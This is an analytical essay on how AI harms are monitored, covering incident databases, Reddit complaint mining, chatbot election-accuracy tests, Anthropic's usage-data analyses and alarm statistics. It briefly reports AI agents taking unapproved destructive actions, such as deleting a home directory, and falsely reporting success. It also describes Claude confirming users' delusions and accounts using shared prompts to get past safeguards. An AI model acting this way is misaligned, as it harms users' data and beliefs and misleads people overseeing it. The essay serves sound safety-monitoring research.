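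| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild | Risk below −0.3, not rising |

The rules are cruder than the definitions. A month with low but rising risk fits two phases, and a month with few incidents can count as "mitigated" even if nobody introduced a safeguard.

Before applying the rules, Abraham and colleagues try to correct the counts in three ways. The first is for delay. If only half of all incidents usually reach the database within two months, an analyst can double the count for a month that ended two months ago. The second divides the count by exposure, such as miles driven. The third estimates how much public attention, measured by Google searches, raises the number of reports, and removes that increase.

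For cars, they could apply only some of this. They had mileage data only from December 2020 to November 2024, so they had to classify raw counts for other months. They didn't adjust for media attention because they judged its effects to be short-lived.

The database had 75 incidents with self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, drawn from 565 reports. Over the period both sources cover, its monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123 with the state's, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Late reporting does not explain the weak correlation. Shifting the news series by two months gave the best match, but the correlation was only 0.199 and not statistically significant.

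The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062, barely better than guessing. The database had no incidents in about 54% of months, while the state recorded collisions in every month, and this accounts for much of the disagreement. In the remaining months the phases matched about a third of the time, against roughly a fifth by chance. So news reports, when there were any, provided a little information, but not enough to rely on.

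The paper gives the shared period as January 2019 to February 2025 and counts 85 months, but those dates span 74, so there is a mistake somewhere in the dates. The percentages match a total of 85 months, since 15.3% is 13 months and 54% is 46. The error probably does not change the conclusion. Even if the 11 extra months were all disagreements and were removed, the phases would have matched in 13 of 74 months, or about 18%.

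The researchers also used an algorithm that looks for turning points by splitting a series into stretches with different averages. It found five in the state's records and three in the database's, but only two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. One of the changes that did not appear in the database's series followed an accident in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended its service. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, measured risk rose slightly over the following six months because the accident and the suspension attracted so much coverage.

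The comparison is a little unfair to the database because the state counts only collisions in California, while the database includes other states, cars with a human supervisor, and events that are not collisions. One of the three incidents rated most severe in the "self-driving" set involved Waze, a navigation app for human drivers, during a wildfire. A more careful selection of incidents might have matched the state's data better. But anyone who relies on the database for a harm without official records will face similar selection problems and be unable to tell how much they matter.

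### Why Abraham and colleagues want experts to decide

Given these results, Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of experts declare the phase, using the statistics as only one input. As evidence of demand for such verdicts, they point to a 2026 blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud a "default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

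To show how a panel might reason about self-driving cars, the researchers set aside the state's records and read the news reports themselves. They left out Teslas, which had human supervisors, and assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so risk depends mainly on how much the cars drive. They then looked for signs of when fleets arrived and left: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, an early Cruise crash in June 2022, and the accident that led to Cruise's exit in October 2023. They say the last two dates mark the start and end of the period of greatest risk in the state's data.

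This is a sensible way to read the reports, but it is a weak test because the researchers had already seen the state's records and no independent panel took part. They also assumed that cars do not get more dangerous, which rules out the change a safety monitor most needs to detect. A better test would give several panels only the news reports, have each panel declare phases, and score the answers against the state's records. Until someone does this, we won't know whether experts do better than the automatic method, which works badly for cars.

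### Deepfakes, where nothing like mileage exists

The researchers' second case covered 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they measured exposure by GitHub stars, which users give to software projects to bookmark them. They added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every two years, because old tools fall out of use.

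They then fitted a model that predicts the number of incidents in a month from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a time trend that can accelerate. The measure of risk is how far reality departs from the prediction:

excess risk = ln(actual incidents) − ln(predicted incidents)

The algorithm found a lasting jump in March 2022, and excess risk stayed about 0.43 standard deviations above average for the next 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm went straight from dormant to endemic, and that the corrected figures showed this about a year before the raw counts, which did not surge until 2023.

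A year's notice would be very valuable if it were reliable, but the date depends on how readily the algorithm splits the series. With half of the settings tested, the algorithm found three stretches and put the lasting jump in March 2022. A different setting produced five stretches and put the jump in January 2023, about when the raw counts rose. The algorithm also used data up to September 2025 to find the break, so the result does not show that anyone could have spotted it in 2022.

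GitHub stars are a weak substitute for mileage because they show programmers' interest in a tool, and someone who makes a fake video with a phone app may never have visited GitHub. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest rate, yet in the analysis with five stretches the excess risk was almost back to average, partly because the number of stars had grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal.

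The word "endemic" can also mislead, because the model's prediction already includes an accelerating trend. A flat line for excess risk therefore means that incidents kept pace with that trend, not that they levelled off. The six-phase rules labelled the period after the jump "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had lastingly reduced the risk. That was reasonable, but it means the published label came from their judgement and not from the data.

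### Complaints on social media

People often describe a problem online long before journalists report it, if they ever do. Rowe and colleagues, whose list of harms came from Reddit, designed their method partly to catch such problems early. They collected 5.7 million posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from the 1,000 Reddit forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026. A language model kept the 575,000 posts that seemed to describe a harm from AI, or serious distress about one. It then wrote a short summary of each post and labelled details such as who was affected and how severe the poster thought the harm was.

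To build the categories, the model extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones until 43,000 remained. It arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, then assigned every post to one or more of them. The researchers checked each stage against their own judgement.

| Stage | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Finding posts about AI harm | 70% of the posts kept were relevant; the filter found a reported 97% of relevant posts |
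| Labelling details | 80% to 100% of labels correct for five of six features; 67% for who was using the AI |
| Summarising | 93% of summaries factual, 96% complete |
| Assigning categories | 89% of labels correct |

The filter probably found less than 97% of the relevant posts. The researchers checked 50 posts that it had kept and 50 that it had rejected, and their figures imply that one of the rejected posts was relevant. But the filter rejected about nine in ten of all posts, so equal samples understate the share of relevant posts it missed. If one in 50 of the roughly five million rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found roughly 80% of them. This estimate depends on a single post, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

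Some of the results are specific enough to act on. Complaints about AI agents taking unapproved actions rose steeply in early 2026, as companies released agents that could operate a user's computer. One person came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others described agents that reported success when they had done nothing, which is especially worrying because a user who believes the report has no reason to complain. Posts mourning a lost AI companion jumped within days of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and again within days of it retiring GPT-4o for good in February 2026.

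Rowe and colleagues say that their method shortens detection from months to days, but they ran it on 18 months of past posts and did not compare its detection dates with those of any other monitor. OpenAI heard the complaints about GPT-4o without this method and briefly brought the model back. The choice of forums may also exaggerate growth, because it would include forums that took up AI harms only in 2026 but leave out any that lost interest in 2025. Because the model built its categories from the most common problems, a new harm with only a few dozen posts might not get its own category. To show that the method gives early warning, someone would have to run it every week, publish what it flags, and see which warnings turn out to matter.

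Reddit's users are unusually young and male, so the posts leave out many of the people most at risk. The researchers also did not systematically test the method in languages other than English. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the author, so harms to society as a whole rarely appear. People cannot post about a harm they have not noticed, such as software unfairly rejecting their job application, and those who suffered the worst harms may be unable to post. The posts are therefore more useful as a list of problems to investigate than as a measure of how common each harm is.

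### Testing chatbots from outside

A voter who misses a registration deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date may never learn of the error, and then it won't appear in the news or on Reddit. Outsiders can find such errors by asking the chatbot questions whose answers they already know.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google's search engine. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the test had collected 151,872 answers about 63 election contests by late October. Of October's answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).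 In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so anyone relying on them could have registered too late.

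Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The objection is fair in principle, since Pu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models behaved differently through the website and the developer interface. But the nonprofit said it got comparable results through Claude's website. If so, the interface does not explain most of the errors. Publishing separate error rates for each would settle the question.

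Other tests in 2026 produced very different headline figures, partly because they counted different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29% of answers to general questions in English, but more than half of the faulty answers were just incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate or outdated answers made up 12% of all answers, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. The company Forum AI found factual errors in almost 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), but its questions covered election news more broadly.

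Harder tasks also produce more failures. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for a complete guide to the ballot at addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many of the errors came from websites that had apparently used AI to produce their information. Because failure rates depend on the task, a single error rate for "chatbots and elections" would mean very little. To find out whether chatbots are improving, testers should ask the same questions through the same interface every month and mark the answers by the same rules.

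Outside testers know how many questions they asked, so they can calculate a rate, which is a great advantage over incident databases. Their tests can also lead directly to repairs. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes how its research helped improve Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German, although limited access to data hindered its work on other chatbots.

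But the 13.9% error rate doesn't measure harm, because it gives every answer in the test equal weight, however many people use each chatbot, and because some voters who receive a wrong date will check it elsewhere. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had looked up election information with AI. To estimate how many of them got a wrong answer, researchers would need to know which chatbots they used and what they asked, and the companies' own records are the best evidence of that.

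## Finding harms in records of how people use AI

AI companies' records contain evidence of harms that are never reported in newspapers or on online forums. Someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages, for example, has good reason to keep quiet about it but still leaves a transcript. The records also include all the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so an analyst can calculate how often a problem occurs.

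Nobody can read millions of conversations, though, and many contain things that users would not want a stranger to read. Anthropic's *Clio* paper (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed published account of a way to address both problems. A language model reads the conversations, and researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

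### From conversations to categories

An analyst chooses a sample of conversations and writes questions about them, such as what task the user is working on. The rest is automatic:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers the questions, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and an algorithm called k-means groups answers whose numbers are close together.
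3. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

If a question has a fixed set of answers, the software just counts the answers. Claude also arranges the groups into broader categories. For example, in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, someone wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. That conversation went into a group about social media captions, within a category about digital marketing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

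Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On invented conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%, perhaps partly because Claude tended not to write realistic examples. Human reviewers of real conversations judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned group.

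### Catching misuse

When Anthropic looks for people who break its rules, it keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to individual accounts. This has uncovered misuse that can't be seen in any single conversation. For example, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but the accounts were part of an automated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Simpler software that looks for matching text would have missed several of these schemes.

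Staff investigate before banning anyone, because a suspicious group may include innocent users. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that the system is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because one person planning an attack would not form a group.

The system can also reveal mistakes in a company's other detectors. Anthropic used classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories such as harmful and harmless. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison would not reveal a harm that both Claude and the classifiers missed.

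### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data. Anthropic believes no AI company had done this before. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts in April and May 2026. The groups never saw the conversations themselves.

Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people divide work with Claude. In over half of conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, though, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. These findings suggest that Claude's mistakes often matter, but they don't measure harm.

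Early results from Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab link users' feelings to Claude's behaviour. Users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. Either could cause the other, since Claude also responds to the user's mood.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is estimating how much time programmers save by using AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more. The method relies on Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR found that such guesses correlated with real completion times from an earlier study. But guesses can correlate perfectly with real times and still be wrong on average. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, every estimated speed-up would be twice as large as it should be. This error would affect comparisons between models less.

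The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports how much the company altered or removed.

| Study | Share of groups altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
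| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it kept most descriptions of misuse and redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic removed all of that question's results because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups.

### When the question creates the answer

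The main problem the pilot exposed was badly worded questions. Claude answers whatever question a researcher writes, even if the conversation contains no evidence for an answer. In an example Anthropic invented, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one, and a study of ordinary conversations will appear to reveal widespread harm.

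The descriptions can exaggerate too. Claude is instructed to slightly favour descriptions that clearly identify harmful behaviour, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". This is useful for finding problems but not for counting them. Anthropic strongly recommends against treating the groups as precise measurements of how often a behaviour occurs, partly because two runs on the same data will produce different groups. It also points out that its 2024 accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations. It is much harder to judge whether Claude gave bad advice or a user was upset than whether a conversation was about tax.

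Researchers normally find badly worded questions by reading some of the conversations, but here they cannot. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, where they could read everything, but WildChat conversations are more often casual or creative than Claude's. Some questions that worked well on WildChat therefore gave misleading results on Claude's conversations.

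Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer "nothing notable" and using fixed categories to measure how common something is. Both should help, but neither can show whether Claude applies the categories correctly. Someone still has to read a sample of conversations and compare their own labels with Claude's. Anthropic could ask users for permission to read theirs. METR's study similarly used only conversations from people who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. Volunteers may not be typical, but their conversations would be a better test than WildChat.

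### Five conversations in 250,000

These errors matter more the rarer a behaviour is. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from American consumers. The last column of the table converts its percentages into numbers of conversations.

| Kind of conversation | Share of sample | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,400 |
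| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The last two numbers may be too high. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) dates the sample to 21–27 September and gives the 0.01% as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, the sample probably contained one rule-breaking request or none. Even if it contained exactly five, sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

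A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50,000 would produce five false positives, enough to account for the whole figure. To be confident that a classifier does better, one would have to run it on about 150,000 harmless conversations without a false positive. But authorised staff could check all five flagged conversations by reading them in an afternoon. Missed cases are harder to find, but if the classifier missed four out of every five, the true rate would still be only about 0.01%. The figure is therefore good evidence that such requests were rare among consumers that week, but it would be nearly useless for detecting a trend, since a rise from five to ten could easily be due to chance or a change in the classifier.

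A small share of conversations may still cause a lot of harm, because one person could use a single conversation to write propaganda that reaches thousands of voters. A serious campaign might also use the developer interface, which this sample did not cover.

Usage data is much better at tracking common behaviour. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times September's share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to want help deciding in less prominent contests, such as those for judges. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data Anthropic released, also found that people sought information more than recommendations, and that they sought more information near elections.

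Such figures could help estimate how many voters received wrong information, which outside tests of chatbots cannot do alone. But Anthropic reports shares of conversations, and to convert these into a number of voters, an outsider also needs the total number of conversations and an estimate of how many each person had. Comparisons with earlier elections are also difficult. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) put election-related activity at just over 1% of use in the weeks before that year's vote, but this included business customers using Claude through the developer interface.

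### Handing over judgement

Some harms are hard to recognise even with the transcript. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values. They call this situational disempowerment. They used Anthropic's system to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

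They rated three kinds of risk from none to severe. The table gives their definitions and the rates The Decoder reported from the study.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
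| Actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions, in several areas of life, to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

In the first kind of case, Claude told users that ordinary coincidences were proof of surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Among users who let Claude decide their actions, some asked it what to write in romantic messages and apparently sent its answers word for word.

These rates measure the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are. Someone who sends a break-up message that Claude wrote may have meant every word. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. They found that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers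 think these figures are probably too low, since most people who regret following Claude's advice will not return to say so. That is plausible, but false positives would inflate the figures.

The published accuracy check does not show how large such errors are. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but there are only four levels. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe conversations, so it would score above 95% on any sample in which fewer than 5% were severe, without finding any of them. An earlier screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

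Overall rates also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate for one of the three risks, compared with under 1% of conversations about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of use, so if many programmers switched to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even though nobody was at greater risk. Studies that track these rates over time should therefore report them separately for each subject.

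Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations on which users had left feedback. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New models came out around then, but the people leaving feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

Users gave conversations rated moderate or severe a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to monitor for harm would therefore count these conversations as successes. Users' approval also helps explain why they seldom complain about such harms.

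OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent can't be compared directly with the estimate that 0.076% of Claude's conversations could severely distort someone's beliefs, because the first counts people and the second counts conversations. Suppose each Claude user has 20 conversations a week. If the potentially distorting conversations each involved a different person, they would affect about 1.5% of users. If each affected person had ten of them, they would affect about 0.15%. Companies should publish both the percentage of users and the percentage of conversations affected.

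Experiments can measure effects on people that transcripts do not show. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI made people less willing to repair conflicts with others. They also cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits to well-being. Experiments cannot show how often these situations arise among millions of users, so experiments and transcript analysis work best together.

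### What the records leave out

Anthropic's records don't cover people who use other companies' chatbots, and those people may use AI quite differently. The pilot also excluded business customers, so it would have missed a health app or a recruitment tool that runs on Claude. If a company bans a group of scammers and they switch to an open-weight model, which may leave no central record, the company's misuse rate will fall, but the public will be no safer. People can also divide a harmful project among several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole plan.

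A company also cannot see what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether a user left her husband after Claude told her to. Anthropic's outside studies use a new random sample each time instead of following the same people for months. This protects privacy, but it makes it very hard to detect whether people are slowly becoming more dependent.

### Who should control the records

Companies have good reasons not to share the conversations. Users have confided private things in these conversations, and publishing the methods people use to get around safeguards would help others do the same. The pilot showed that outsiders can still investigate their own questions without seeing any transcripts. Its researchers were free to publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, and the company released the grouped data for others to analyse.

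However, this independence relied on Anthropic's cooperation. The company chose three groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, had the final say over which results to share, and can decide whether there will be another round. The work was also much too slow to serve as an alarm, though its pace was fine for research. The partnerships began in February 2026, and Anthropic published the first findings in August.

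A more basic problem is that Claude judges conversations in which Claude took part. If it fails to recognise a certain kind of bad advice, it may both give that advice and rate it as harmless. Using another company's model as a second judge would help, but both models might miss some of the same harms, so people need to check as well. A regulator could appoint auditors with a legal duty of confidentiality to read a few hundred conversations, flagged and unflagged, and publish how often they disagreed with Claude's ratings. This would mean a real loss of privacy for a few hundred users, but everyone else would learn whether they can trust the published rates. If the auditors asked the same questions about several companies' records in the same week, they could also find out whether a problem was specific to one chatbot.

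## Deciding when a change in the data is an alarm

An alarm can concern one person, such as a user who may be planning suicide, or a change across a whole population, such as a rise in dangerous advice since the last model update. In both cases, someone has to choose the alarm threshold. This choice is hard even with a good detector, because the rarer a problem is, the larger the share of flags that will be wrong.

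### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot has one million weekly users and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. A detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the signs | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Does not show them | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
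| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or 12%, are correct. If p is the base rate, s the share of true cases that the detector catches, and f the share of other people it wrongly flags (the false positive rate), then:

share of flags that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Catching more of the true cases hardly helps. Even if the detector found all 1,500, only 13% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate, f, matters much more because it applies to nearly a million people. For half the flags to be correct, false flags would have to fall to 1,350, so f would have to be 1,350/998,500, or about 0.14%.

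If one user in a million were planning a mass killing, the original detector would flag about 10,000 innocent people among those million users and have a 90% chance of flagging the planner. About one flag in 11,000 would be correct. With the lower false positive rate of 0.14%, the detector would still wrongly flag about 1,400 people. OpenAI compares its own task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

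A second check can remove most false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 11,335 flagged users, it would keep 1,215 of the true cases and only about 100 of the false ones, so 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the two detectors together would miss 19% of true cases instead of 10%. This also assumes that their errors are unrelated. If both flag a novelist's questions as a real plan, the second check will remove few of those errors. People could do the second check instead, but at five minutes per user, one week's flags would take them about 945 hours.

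False positives also distort trends. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1% after a software update, the detector will flag about 1,000 more people a week, the same increase that a 75% rise in the number of users at risk would cause. A company can guard against this by running each new version of its detector on the same set of human-labelled conversations and publishing how the error rates changed.

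### Small rises that add up

Suppose a regulator usually receives 10 reports of dangerous medical advice from chatbots each week. If reports arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the standard deviation of the weekly count is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above average, which here means above 19.5. This rule catches sudden jumps, but it tests each week separately. Counts of 11, 16, 17 and 15 in consecutive weeks would not set it off, although they average almost 15.

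The cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total S of how far the counts exceed a reference value k:

S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + count − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 12.5, h = 10 and S starting at 0, the same four weeks give:

| Week | Reports | Reports minus 12.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1.5 | 0 |
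| 2 | 16 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 17 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.5 | 10.5 (alarm) |

The reference value, k, is halfway between the usual 10 reports a week and the 15 that the regulator wants to detect. A week with 13 or more reports is more likely if the true average has risen to 15 than if it is still 10, and the reverse is true of a week with 12 or fewer. S therefore adds up evidence for a rise. Because S can't fall below zero, a long quiet period can't push it so low that it hides a later increase. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that, for a given rate of false alarms, placing k halfway gives the shortest average delay in detecting a rise of the chosen size.

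A lower h raises the alarm sooner, but harmless runs of high counts also set it off more often. With h = 7, the alarm would have come in week three. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on quality control in factories, compares a cumulative sum test with the three-standard-deviation rule. The comparison assumes bell-shaped data and covers changes in both directions, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, both measured in standard deviations. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm.

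| True change, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation rule | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly data, the cumulative sum would detect a rise of one standard deviation in about ten weeks, while the simple rule would take about ten months and raise more false alarms. The simple rule is slightly faster for very large jumps, so factories often use both. Lowering the cumulative sum's h from 5 to 4 would shorten the ten-week delay by only two weeks, but false alarms would come every 168 weeks instead of every 465.

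The chapter also describes a useful adjustment for the period after a repair, which is to start S at half of h instead of zero. The test then detects a remaining problem of one standard deviation after an average of 6.4 observations instead of 10.4, while the average gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 observations to 430. A regulator could make this adjustment after a developer says it has fixed a chatbot.

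Factories usually know what normal output looks like, whereas a chatbot's normal level of complaints keeps changing. If use grows by 3% a week and the advice gets no worse, the expected count will pass 12.5 in the eighth week, and S will then tend to climb until it sets off an alarm. The regulator can avoid this by setting k each week at 1.25 times the number of reports it expects from that week's use. News coverage is harder to allow for. One widely read story may prompt fifty people to report things that happened months ago, and the test will count each report as new evidence.

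### Finding the group that suffers most

A steady total can hide a harm that falls mainly on one group. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find these groups from individuals' complaints about a particular system, such as a lender's software. Their test compares each group's share of complaints with its share of users. A group that makes up 10% of users but sends 25% of complaints is over-represented by a factor of 2.5. The people running the test choose a factor β, and the test flags a group once there is strong evidence that its share of complaints is more than β times its share of users.

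People monitoring for harms would like to check the data after every report to avoid delay, but an ordinary significance test is not designed for repeated checks. If the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on a single check, repeating it after every report will almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually.

One of the methods in the paper solves this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the test checks whether the group sends more than 20% of reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. Each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler has no advantage. By a theorem called Ville's inequality,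 the chance of the money ever reaching $10 is then at most one in ten, however long the betting continues. If it does reach $10, the group probably sends more than 20% of reports.

Suppose the group actually sends half of all reports. Every two reports then typically multiply the money by 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26, so it reaches $10 after about 20 reports. (The real method adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.)

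Testing many groups creates more chances for a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore divide the permitted risk by the number of groups, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With 29 groups, the gambler's money must reach $290 before the test flags any of them, which takes about 49 reports in this example. With 290 groups, it would take about 69 reports, only 20 more, because the money grows by multiplication.

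### From too many reports to too much harm

A group may send many reports because it suffers more harm or because its members complain more readily. Dai and colleagues prove that a limit on the second explanation gives a minimum for the first. Let Y mean that a user suffers the harm, R that a user sends a report, and G that a user belongs to the group. The group's relative risk, RR, is its rate of harm divided by the average rate:

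RR = P(Y | G) / P(Y)

Now assume that the group sends at most b times as many reports for each case of harm as the population does:

P(R | G) / P(Y | G) ≤ b × P(R) / P(Y)

Multiplying both sides by P(Y | G) / P(R) gives:

P(R | G) / P(R) ≤ b × RR

By Bayes' rule, the left side equals P(G | R) / P(G), which is the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. If that ratio is at least β, then β ≤ b × RR, and so:

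RR ≥ β / b

For example, if a group is over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least 1.75, and no group over-reports by more than 25%, the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The proof is simple and correct, but one cannot determine b, the limit on over-reporting, from the reports alone.

### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the method on myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Doctors have since confirmed that COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of it, especially in young men. The researchers took reports of myocarditis after vaccination from a US government database, put them in order of arrival, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They allowed a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any group.

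With β = 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β = 3, it would have flagged the men after 80 reports, two weeks later than with β = 2. A faster method flagged the men after 34 reports, on 22 February, but its guarantee against false alarms is reliable only for large numbers of reports.

These dates are impressive because the studies that identified young men as the worst affected group came later, but the researchers already knew which illness to look for. In early 2021, someone would have had to choose myocarditis from all the reported symptoms, perhaps because of early case studies, or test every symptom and accept a stricter threshold. The database also lacked the number of people vaccinated in each combination of age and sex, so Dai and colleagues estimated these numbers by multiplying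 the share of vaccinated people in each age band by the share of each sex.

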